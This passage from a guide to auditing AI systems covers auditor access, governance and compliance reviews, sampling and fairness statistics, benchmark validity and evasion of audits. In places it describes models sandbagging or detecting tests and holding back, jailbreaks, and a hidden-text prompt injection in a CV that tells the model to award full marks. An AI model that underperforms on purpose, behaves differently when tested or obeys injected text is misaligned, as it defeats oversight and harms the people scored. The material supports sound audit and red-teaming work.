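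Privacy measures can defeat the purpose of an audit. The CV vendor could safely remove applicants' names and addresses from its logs. If it also removed their sex and first language, the auditor could not check whether the tool treats women or second-language writers unfairly.

### Testing without permission

Outsiders who haven't been hired to audit a system usually have only the access of an ordinary customer, which the company can revoke. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. A researcher who tries to get weapon instructions from a model in order to report the problem breaks the same rule as someone who wants the weapon. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

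Researchers may respond by studying safer and less important problems, or by sharing serious findings only with friends. Some companies run access programmes, but applicants with connections there seem to do better. The evidence for these effects comes mainly from informal discussions among researchers, so it does not show how common they are.

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. To keep out people who only pretend to do research, the company could let universities or non-profits decide whose accounts deserve protection, or it could review suspensions through a transparent appeal.

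Researchers need both promises, since one who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose their account. A company's promises don't bind public prosecutors, however, and a protected outsider still sees only the system's outputs. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would take care not to leave harm for which nobody is liable.

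### Choosing the access for a particular audit

A practical way to choose is to start from the claim, list the ways it could be false, and ask for the access that would reveal each one. Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help. The auditor's list might be:

- **The model has the skill but refuses to use it in tests.** A user with a good jailbreak could get past the refusals, so the auditor needs a version without refusal training and with the filters off.
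- **The model does badly on purpose.** The auditor needs to read its reasoning text and to fine-tune it on a few correct solutions.
- **The auditor's test set-up is too weak.** Models often do better with good software tools around them, so the auditor needs the developer's own tools and enough time to adapt the tests.
- **The developer's staff have seen the model succeed.** The auditor needs the full internal results, including abandoned tests, and private interviews with the people who ran them.

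The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights or the whole training dataset for anything on this list. For each item, the auditor and the developer can agree on the arrangement that protects the secret while weakening the evidence as little as possible. For example, the fine-tuning could take place on the developer's servers, and two auditors could read the internal results on-site.

If the developer refuses a request, the auditor should state in the report what it could not rule out as a result. For example, if the developer allowed everything except fine-tuning, the auditor would report that it could not rule out that the model was doing badly on purpose.

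## Auditing the organisation

Suppose the developer of the CV tool hires a governance auditor to examine how it manages risk. One of the developer's written rules is "no model is released without a signed risk review", and the auditor wants to know whether staff followed it all year.

### Scope, responsibilities and evidence

The auditor and the developer start by agreeing which period, departments and rules the audit will cover, and what the words in those rules mean. For example, they decide whether "released" includes a preview for three customers, or a model that only the developer's own staff use. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post by an outside critic, accuses Anthropic of breaking its own safety framework, and part of its argument depends on whether giving a few customers early access to a model counted as public deployment. An auditor who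 leaves such definitions until after the testing will be under pressure to choose ones that let the company pass.

Next, the auditor establishes who prepares the risk review, who signs it, who can stop a release, and who takes over when the signatory is away. This can produce findings before any testing. For example, the person who signs the reviews might earn a bonus for launching on time.

The auditor then collects evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts evidence into four tiers, which would apply to the release rule roughly as follows.

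| Tier | Examples | What it can show about the release rule |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Someone is responsible for risk reviews |
| Procedural | Written procedures, approval emails | A procedure exists, and staff have used it at least sometimes |
| Operational | Staff interviews, following a release from start to finish | How staff carry out reviews, including any shortcuts |
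| Technical | System logs, the auditor's own tests | Which models went out and when, and whether the software blocks an unreviewed one |

The auditor should interview people at several levels. An executive can describe the policy and a release manager can describe the usual steps, but an engineer is more likely to know what happens when a customer is waiting and the review isn't ready. The auditor asks all of them the same questions and follows up where the answers differ.

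Staff may withhold information from an auditor. According to Homewood and colleagues, they may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, have a financial stake in the company's success, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help, as can a clear statement from management about what staff may tell the auditor.

### Testing whether a control worked

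The release rule is a control, which is a policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk. The rule can be well designed, in that it would prevent unreviewed releases if everyone followed it, and still fail for months. One properly completed review helps the auditor understand the design, but it is very weak evidence that people followed the rule for the rest of the year.

Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these filters were off for 11 months in the company's chats with contractors, which came to 133 million exchanges. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, and the company did not notice until April 2026. An auditor who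 had read the policy on filters, or watched them block a request in the public product, would probably have found nothing wrong.

To test the release rule, the auditor takes the releases from the logs of the system that puts models into service, not from the company's own list. A list that staff compile from their review files will leave out exactly the releases that nobody reviewed. For each release in the log, the auditor finds the risk review and checks that:

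- it covers the same version of the model;
- the signature is dated before the release;
- the person who signed had the authority to do so at the time;
- the developer met any conditions in the review before the release.

The logs may also have gaps, as Anthropic's did, so the auditor should compare them with records another team keeps, such as customers' bills.

### How many records to check

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 releases, counting every small update to every model, and the auditor checks *n* of them at random. If a fraction *p* of all releases lacked a proper review, the chance of finding no exceptions in the sample is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the highest *p* that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives:

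*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor checks a random sample of 59 records from 1,000 releases and finds that every sampled release was reviewed as required, the 95% upper bound on the exception rate is 4.95%. The auditor can then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of releases broke the rule, although dozens of the 1,000 could still have gone unreviewed. A clean sample of 25 records gives a bound of 11.3%, and getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean records.

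One exception among the 59 raises the bound to about 7.8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one exception and still claim a bound below 5% should plan to check 93 records. The reason for the exception matters too, because a lost form is less worrying than a manager who overruled the reviewers. A random sample is as likely to include a minor bug fix as a new flagship model, so it would be sensible to check every major release, sample the rest and report the two results separately.

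The formula isn't much use for a firm with only six releases a year, since six clean records give a bound of 39%. But the auditor of such a firm can check every release instead of sampling. If all six had proper reviews, the auditor can report, with no sampling error, that the firm kept the rule every time that year. The 39% bound is relevant only when using the six releases to predict future ones, and it is high because six releases are weak evidence.

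Other evidence can help predict whether future releases will be reviewed. The auditor could include earlier years, but 18 clean releases over three years would still leave a bound of 15%, and the procedure may have changed during that time. A better test would be to ask an engineer to try to release a dummy model without a review. If the software blocks the attempt and only a few people can change the software, that is stronger evidence than six signatures that the next release will be reviewed.

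All these tests need a control that has been running for a while. Stan reports that the signatories of the White House accord have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place, a month after their deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who reported in February could assess the design of any new controls but would have only a few weeks of operation to test.

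### Corrections and the report

Before reporting, the auditor lets the developer check the draft for factual errors. The developer might point out that the auditor misread a date, or that a missing review was in another filing system, but it should not negotiate the conclusion. If a missing review turns up only after the developer has seen the draft, the auditor should find out when the file was created. The final report states which controls the auditor tested, how many records it checked and who chose them, what exceptions it found, and what it could not examine.

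### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

Few researchers have observed a governance audit from the inside. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes the audit at AstraZeneca that later became part of Mökander's thesis. AstraZeneca, which had more than 76,000 employees, published its ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020. About a year later, an outside firm assessed how far the company had adopted them.

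The auditors examined company-wide structures and then looked at selected projects in depth, using interviews and sample documents. They did not test any AI system or review code or datasets. This fairly light audit still took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to three or four people working full-time. The two researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people.

AstraZeneca had trouble deciding what counted as AI. Its internal audit staff worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians did not want extra bureaucracy for methods they had used for years. One manager said they had no AI projects, only "large scale analytics". The company settled on a list of examples instead of a definition. The rules did not cover an ordinary statistical test, but did cover an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical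 trial.

This was a practical solution, but it did not produce a full inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects to examine closely. The sampling formula doesn't work when managers choose the projects, because a clean result then puts no upper bound on the problems in the others, however many projects the auditors examine.

Different parts of the company also understood risk differently, with research staff tending to think of patients and commercial staff of contracts and money. Even during the audit, some staff had not heard of the document that explained how to apply the principles. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, a participant answered, "I don't know to be honest", and explained that the outside supplier had not provided it. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that audits only the systems it builds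 itself may end up outsourcing the risky ones.

The upcoming audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures. It also took so much attention that one interviewee had to remind colleagues that the audit was not the reason for the work. The study did not measure whether any AI system became safer or fairer as a result.

### Reviewing a developer against its own framework

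Homewood and colleagues propose a similar exercise for frontier developers, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its published safety framework. They call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to manage the risks. When they wrote in May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two of these, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

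The reviewer can grade each promise as it stands, which takes little work but doesn't clarify vague promises. Alternatively, the company can translate its promises into objectives and controls before the review. For instance, a company might promise to keep its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough to deploy) accurate after release. The controls could include assigning two named people to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. The reviewer could also grade each process on a maturity scale, from "reactive" to "optimized", but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

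Controls are the best of these options because they give the reviewer something definite to test. But a company could hold every meeting on schedule and still have a wrong safety case because nobody at the meetings had read the latest test results. The company may also hire a professional firm to write the controls. Desai points out that a firm's objectivity is doubtful if it assesses controls it helped design, so a different firm should do the review.

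Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition:

- **Minimalist:** one of the four largest accounting firms reads structural documents, and the company announces that a review took place.
- **More ambitious:** an AI evaluation firm joins the accountants. They also read procedural documents, interview staff and use a short list of controls. The company publishes the overall result.
- **Comprehensive:** the reviewers include several kinds of specialist, use all four tiers of evidence and test a detailed set of controls. The company publishes a summary report.

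At the two higher levels, reviews are annual, and the company delays certain actions, such as deploying a model, until it complies in key areas. Homewood and colleagues consider the two lower levels achievable for a leading developer's first review. The minimalist version would be cheap, but it would be unlikely to detect even one unreviewed release, and announcing it could reassure people much more than it should.

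### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

A company can follow all its procedures and still reason badly about risk. In a report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses that argument.

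Most of Anthropic's tests of its models' autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR disputed several points:

- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
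- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results towards lower risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
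- A model that can't replace researchers might still speed up AI progress dangerously, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the overall direction.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without making an explicit argument for this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

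Anthropic did not redact anything from the review, although it had the right to veto publication. But the risk report relied on internal tests, monitoring data and survey responses that the public could not see. METR saw the survey questions and some of the monitoring results, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered five redacted passages. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of the disagreements between METR and Anthropic. METR found the redactions broadly reasonable, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Other auditors could easily use the same four tests.

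METR also handled corrections well. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the survey, so METR published two versions of its review. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other omitted the problems those changes would fix, so readers could see what the review had led Anthropic to correct.

METR learned about the unanswered question only through private correspondence with Anthropic. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of a later report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who rely on a company's own account can find gaps in its argument, but they will have trouble discovering that it has misreported its evidence.

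### Whether governance audits reward paperwork

Critics object that a company can pass a governance audit by producing the right documents. One AstraZeneca employee complained that the auditors discussed only basic assumptions and the completeness of documentation, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". Mökander and Floridi reply that auditing a company's processes requires less confidential information and can improve systems the company has not built yet. They concede that an audit without technical tests cannot verify what AI systems do to people.

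The critics are right about audits that stop at documents, and testing controls only partly answers their objection. Suppose all 59 risk reviews in the sample have valid signatures, but the signatories typically had the file open for three minutes and never refused a release. The control would pass the test even though it may have prevented nothing. An auditor should therefore read some of the reviews closely, ask the signatories what would have made them refuse, and look for releases that changed because of a review.

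There is little evidence on whether governance audits reduce harm. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, but also warn that staff may change their behaviour only around the time of a scheduled review. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a later study of AstraZeneca, reports that the company got valuable feedback from outside review. But three of the study's authors helped run AI governance at the company, and useful feedback does not show that the review led to fewer harmful systems.

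A large company could test this. Suppose it has 40 business units and audits 20 of them this year, chosen at random, and the rest next year. Before the second round, technical testers who don't know which units have been audited look for serious faults in AI systems from all 40. If the audited units have much better documents but just as many faults, the critics are right. The measured difference between the two groups might be smaller than the true effect of the audits, because units waiting for an audit could start improving early.

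There are too few frontier developers for an experiment like this, but auditors could learn from incidents. After each serious failure, someone would check whether the last audit had covered the control that failed and, if so, whether the control had passed. For instance, if an auditor had passed Anthropic's filters during the 11 months when they were off for contractors, other auditors would have learned to send test requests through every route into a model, including those that only contractors use.

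## Testing the model and the application

The right test for an AI system depends on the claim the auditor is checking. Testing whether the CV tool marks down candidates for taking parental leave requires a different design from testing whether the developer's model can write a working cyberattack.

### Testing from outside

In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues described five research designs for examining an algorithm from outside the company. They had search engines and video sites in mind, but the designs also apply to the CV tool.

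| Design | What the auditor would do | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the vendor's program and its instructions to the model | The tool contains a particular rule |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask real applicants about themselves and their results | Results differed between groups in the survey |
| Scraping audit | Send many automated requests and record the responses | The tool gave these responses to these requests |
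| Sock puppet audit | Have a program submit invented applicants who differ in one detail | That detail changes the score |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to submit the invented applications | The same, without automated accounts |

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading the code would reveal much, even though it looks like the most direct method. Harmful discrimination usually comes from a program and its data together, so it rarely appears as a line in the program. Even after Reddit published most of the code that ranked its posts, expert programmers disagreed in public about what part of it did. A language model is even harder to read, since its behaviour depends on billions of weights. The vendor's instructions to the model are worth reading because they are in plain English, but the auditor must still check that the model follows them.

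A survey of applicants doesn't disturb the tool, but it can't establish causes. Women in the survey might have got fewer interviews because they applied for more competitive jobs. Some people will also misremember their results or decline to discuss them. Scraping doesn't rely on people's memories. A journalist at The Atlantic requested one Netflix web address after another and found 76,897 film categories. This was good evidence of what Netflix's system had produced, but not of why, because the journalist couldn't change one factor at a time.

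The sock puppet audit most closely resembles the old experiments with invented résumés. Its main drawback is putting false data into a real system, so an employer might waste time on an applicant who doesn't exist. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, partly because a lawyer had advised one of them that automated collection was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That reason has been weaker since 2020, when a federal court ruled, in a case Sandvig had helped to bring, that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. An auditor with the vendor's consent can avoid both problems by sending invented résumés to a separate copy of the tool.

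The auditor should analyse such CVs in pairs. Suppose the auditor writes 50 CVs and submits each one twice, with and without a year of parental leave, and the leave lowers the score by 4 points on average. Scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across CVs, but the gap within a pair has a standard deviation of only 8. If the auditor treats the results as two unrelated groups, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about 8 points, too wide to detect the 4-point effect. If the auditor averages the 50 gaps instead, the margin is about 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same method for comparing two models that have answered the same questions.

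### Benchmarks, red-teaming and repeat tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It can support the claim that one model does better than another on tasks of that kind, or that a model reaches a required score. To extend the claim to other tasks, the auditor needs a reason to think the benchmark represents them.

Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible. Suppose a tester hides a line of white text in a CV that tells the model to award 100 points, and the score rises from 41 to 100. That one success proves the attack works on that version of the tool, but not how often real applicants try it. If the testers go a week without a success, the tool may still be unsafe, because they may have missed an attack that someone else will find. A red-team report should therefore state how many people took part, for how long and with what tools. Once the testers have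 found a failure, the auditor can build a benchmark to measure how often it occurs.

The auditor can also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. Suppose the developer reports that its model gave harmful answers to 30 of 2,000 requests, or 1.5%. The auditor picks 200 of the requests at random, runs them again and scores the answers independently. The auditor should expect about three harmful answers. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples, so if the auditor finds 12, the developer may have scored the answers leniently or tested a different version of the model.

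A close match is evidence that the developer reported its results accurately, but not that the 2,000 requests were a good test, because the auditor has repeated any mistakes in their design.

### What a truthfulness score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Mökander and colleagues use truthfulness to illustrate the problem of establishing it. A language model learns regularities in text, and nothing in that process inherently favors the real world over an equally coherent invented one. Philosophers also disagree about what truth is. Realists think there is one objective truth, at least about nature, while relativists think truth depends on conventions. Mökander and colleagues don't want auditors to wait for this dispute to end. Courts decide every day whether statements are false, and auditors can likewise adopt a practical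 definition and judge it by how well it works.

Their example of a practical test was TruthfulQA, which uses questions that can prompt a model to repeat common misconceptions. The percentage score could misrepresent how truthful the model is for several reasons, even though it looks precise.

The reference answers contain some errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the test, reports that an outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100 answers, though its researchers suspected that the checker was wrong in some cases. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that other answers are now out of date. A model can also avoid falsehoods by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so the test also scores how informative the answers are. An auditor who reports only the truthfulness score could give such a model a good review.

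*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. For example, if only one option is correct, two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong. The test's creators responded with a new version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length, where possible, and acknowledged in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the old format might measure test-taking skill.

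The new version also has shortcuts. In September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* reported that 25% of the new version's true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A basic statistical classifier using six features of style, without access to the questions, told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. The researchers then removed the pairs in which style most clearly revealed the true answer. This left 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to guessing.

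How much this flaw matters depends on the audit criterion. The ranking of 14 models stayed largely the same on the cleaned version, so the flawed version may still be adequate for judging which of two models is better. The flaw matters more if the criterion requires a score of 80%, because a model could earn part of that score by recognising a style.

TruthfulQA would cover only a narrow part of truthfulness even if it had no flaws. Mökander and colleagues warn that a model with a strong score may still be untruthful in a specialised field. *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the question of whether truthfulness tests merely track general capabilities. The CV vendor mainly needs to know whether the model invents qualifications when it reads a CV. A more valid test would have the model summarise 500 real CVs and have people count the statements in each summary that the CV does not support.

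Tests for applications have similar problems. Mökander and colleagues mention StereoSet, which measures stereotyping, and RealToxicityPrompts, which measures toxic language using scores from another AI tool that has its own weaknesses. People from different cultures and groups disagree about which remarks are toxic, and a model trained to avoid such remarks may also suppress writing by or about marginalised people. Mökander and colleagues therefore prefer to test each product in its own setting and to combine the scores with interviews with its users.

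Weak construct validity is common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Some benchmarks are also limited by the material they are drawn from. AIME, for instance, is a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

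### How benchmarks wear out

The other benchmarks that Mökander and colleagues suggested in 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. For general performance, they named GLUE, which combines several language tasks in one score, its harder successor SuperGLUE, and BIG-bench, which included tasks that seemed beyond the models of the time. For robustness, they named AdvGLUE, which tests models on inputs designed to mislead them. They already knew that GLUE was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched near the top. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that models master the easy questions first, and those questions then no longer help to tell models apart.

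Developers have since moved on to harder tests such as GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had no reported scores on MMLU, a broad exam on which several leading models had passed 90%. An auditor shouldn't assume that every missing score is due to saturation, because a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or to make its model look better.

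*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks by comparing the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models with the expected noise. It classed 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

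The figure of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that 10,000 questions counted as 100. This increases the estimated noise and makes benchmarks look more saturated. When they used the real number of questions, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The evidence for widespread saturation is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact count.

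A saturated test can give an auditor all the evidence a criterion requires, for example when the test is valid and shows that every model reads dates correctly 99.9% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation a problem only when scores bunch together for some reason other than mastery of the task. They found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers and questions that had leaked into training data. Before using an old benchmark, an auditor should read a sample of the questions that the best models still get wrong, because the answer key may contain errors.

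### Calculating an impact ratio

For the claim that the CV tool treats women worse than men, the auditor can use records of real applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for one category of job, and employers shortlist 200 of the men and 140 of the women. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's:

0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70

This is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. To see how much of the gap could be due to chance, the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally large departures from equality but are the same distance from 1 only on a logarithmic scale.

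If *n* people apply and a proportion *p* succeed, the variance of the observed rate is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A small change in *p* changes ln *p* by about 1/*p* times as much, so the variance of ln *p* is about:

(1/*p*²) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = (1 − *p*)/(*np*)

The log of the impact ratio is the log of the women's rate minus the log of the men's. The two groups contain different people, so the variances add up, and *np* is simply the number of people on the shortlist. The standard error of the log ratio is therefore:

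√(0.86/140 + 0.80/200) = √0.01014 = 0.1007

The log of 0.70 is −0.357. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from −0.554 to −0.159. Converting these back from logarithms gives a range of 0.57 to 0.85.

With 100 applicants in each group and the same rates, employers shortlist 20 men and 14 women. The standard error becomes √(0.86/14 + 0.80/20), or 0.318, and the interval widens to between 0.37 and 1.31.

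In the larger group, the interval excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the criterion concerns what happened to these applicants, the tool fails because their ratio was 0.70, regardless of the interval. But the auditor can't claim with 95% confidence that the underlying ratio, which would also apply to future applicants, is below 0.80. At the same rates, supporting that claim would require about 2,200 applicants in each group.

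In the smaller group, the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a moderate advantage. The auditor should report that the evidence is insufficient. A vendor might prefer the phrase "no statistically significant difference", but readers could easily take it to mean that the tool is fair. The criterion for the vendor's contract avoids this problem by applying only to job categories with at least 200 applicants of each sex.

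As with the Barcelona records, neither result shows what caused the gap. The paired CVs are better evidence about causes than the shortlisting records, which better show what happened to real people.

The threshold's standing in US federal law is also uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which issued the guidelines with other agencies, has proposed to rescind them. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC planned a final decision for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* (Allen and Timko) reports that four states have written liability for unequal outcomes into their own laws, and that some of them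 have adopted the federal guidelines. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) reports that experts advise employers to keep doing disparate impact analyses. An auditor can still use 0.80, but should say which law, contract or policy it comes from.

### Many comparisons and related items

An auditor who makes enough comparisons will find a gap by chance. Suppose the CV tool is perfectly fair and the auditor checks 20 job categories, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold for each category to 0.25%. The gap among the 2,000 applicants would still count as significant, because chance would produce one that large only about four times in 10,000.

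The correction also makes real discrimination easier to miss, especially in small categories. A reasonable compromise is to treat gaps that fail the stricter test as leads and check them again with the next quarter's applicants. The auditor should also list the comparisons before seeing the data and report all of them. Otherwise a vendor could try several ways of grouping the applicants and publish the one that looks best.

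Related test items make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose the auditor checks how well the model reads 1,000 job titles and dates, ten from each of 100 CVs by people who learned English as adults, and the model gets 88% right. If the items were independent, the 95% interval would be 86% to 90%. But a confusing layout can make the model misread every item on a CV. If the correlation between items on the same CV is 0.5, the variance of the accuracy estimate is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large. The 1,000 items then provide about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the interval widens to 83% to 93%.

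Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For every pair of items within a group of related items, the auditor multiplies together their distances from the average score and adds the products to the ordinary variance calculation. If a model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44.

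A model's answers can also vary when it gets the same question twice. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The auditor can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example of Miller's where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each one four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to make the answers more uniform, because this changes the behaviour under test.

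Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *TriEval* (2026), a system for assessing bias, toxicity and truthfulness, used the first 60 questions of TruthfulQA. A score of 80% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, assuming the questions are a random sample, which the first 60 in a file may not be.

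### Failures too rare to see

Suppose the developer's model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests that the auditor sends it. The formula used for a clean sample of release records gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or about 0.3%. If people make a million such requests a day, the result is compatible with up to about 3,000 harmful answers a day. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once a day at that volume, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

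The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor wrote ten requests and reworded each one 100 times, and all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials. The upper bound is then 26%.

A more serious difficulty is that attackers don't choose requests at random. The bound applies to requests like those in the test, but an attacker will search for an unusual one that works and may then publish it. Anyone who copies it could succeed nearly every time, even if the audit found a low average failure rate.

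For minor failures, the auditor can extend the test by monitoring the product in use. This provides millions of real trials, provided someone can recognise the failures among them. Waiting for examples is unacceptable when a failure could kill many people, so the auditor also needs other evidence, such as red-teaming by specialists and proof that a separate safeguard would stop a harmful answer.

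### Tests that try too little

A model's failure on a test doesn't prove a developer's claim that the model can't do something dangerous, because the tester may have tried too little. This is known as weak elicitation. Bean and colleagues report that formatting requirements can lower scores, as 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, which some models have difficulty producing. A model that finds a security flaw but formats the answer wrongly could score zero. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries.

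The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack each time it tries. A test with one attempt per task would give it a score of about 10%. An attacker who can see whether an attack has worked will keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

If the model completes an attack, the auditor knows that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out the capability. The model might succeed with different instructions, other tools or more attempts, or it may have recognised the test and held back.

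To make a failure more informative, the auditor can increase the effort in steps, with more attempts, better software tools and some fine-tuning on correct solutions. If the score is still rising at the last step, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. If it has levelled off, the auditor has better evidence of a limit, though another team might still find a method that works. The auditor can also compare the result with the developer's best internal score. If the auditor's score is much lower, the audit has probably missed something.

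Auditors should not try to get a model's best possible performance when they are testing claims about ordinary use. The CV tool's auditor should keep the vendor's instructions, settings and number of attempts, because those determine what happens to applicants. If the auditor rewrote the instructions to improve the model's performance, the tool might pass while employers kept using the version that marks applicants down for parental leave.

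## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

Even if the CV tool passes a well-designed fairness test, the result could be wrong for the tool that employers use. The vendor might have shown the auditor a special version, or changed the tool after the audit. The model might also have detected the test and behaved differently, without anyone at the vendor intending that.

### When the company shows the auditor something else

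Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on roads.

An AI company could cheat more easily, because the auditor's requests arrive at its own servers and it can answer them with any model it likes. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, stated a version of this problem formally. Call the audited model *h* and the auditor's set of questions *S*. After the audit, the company may switch to any model *h′* that gives the same answers to those questions:

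*h′*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*

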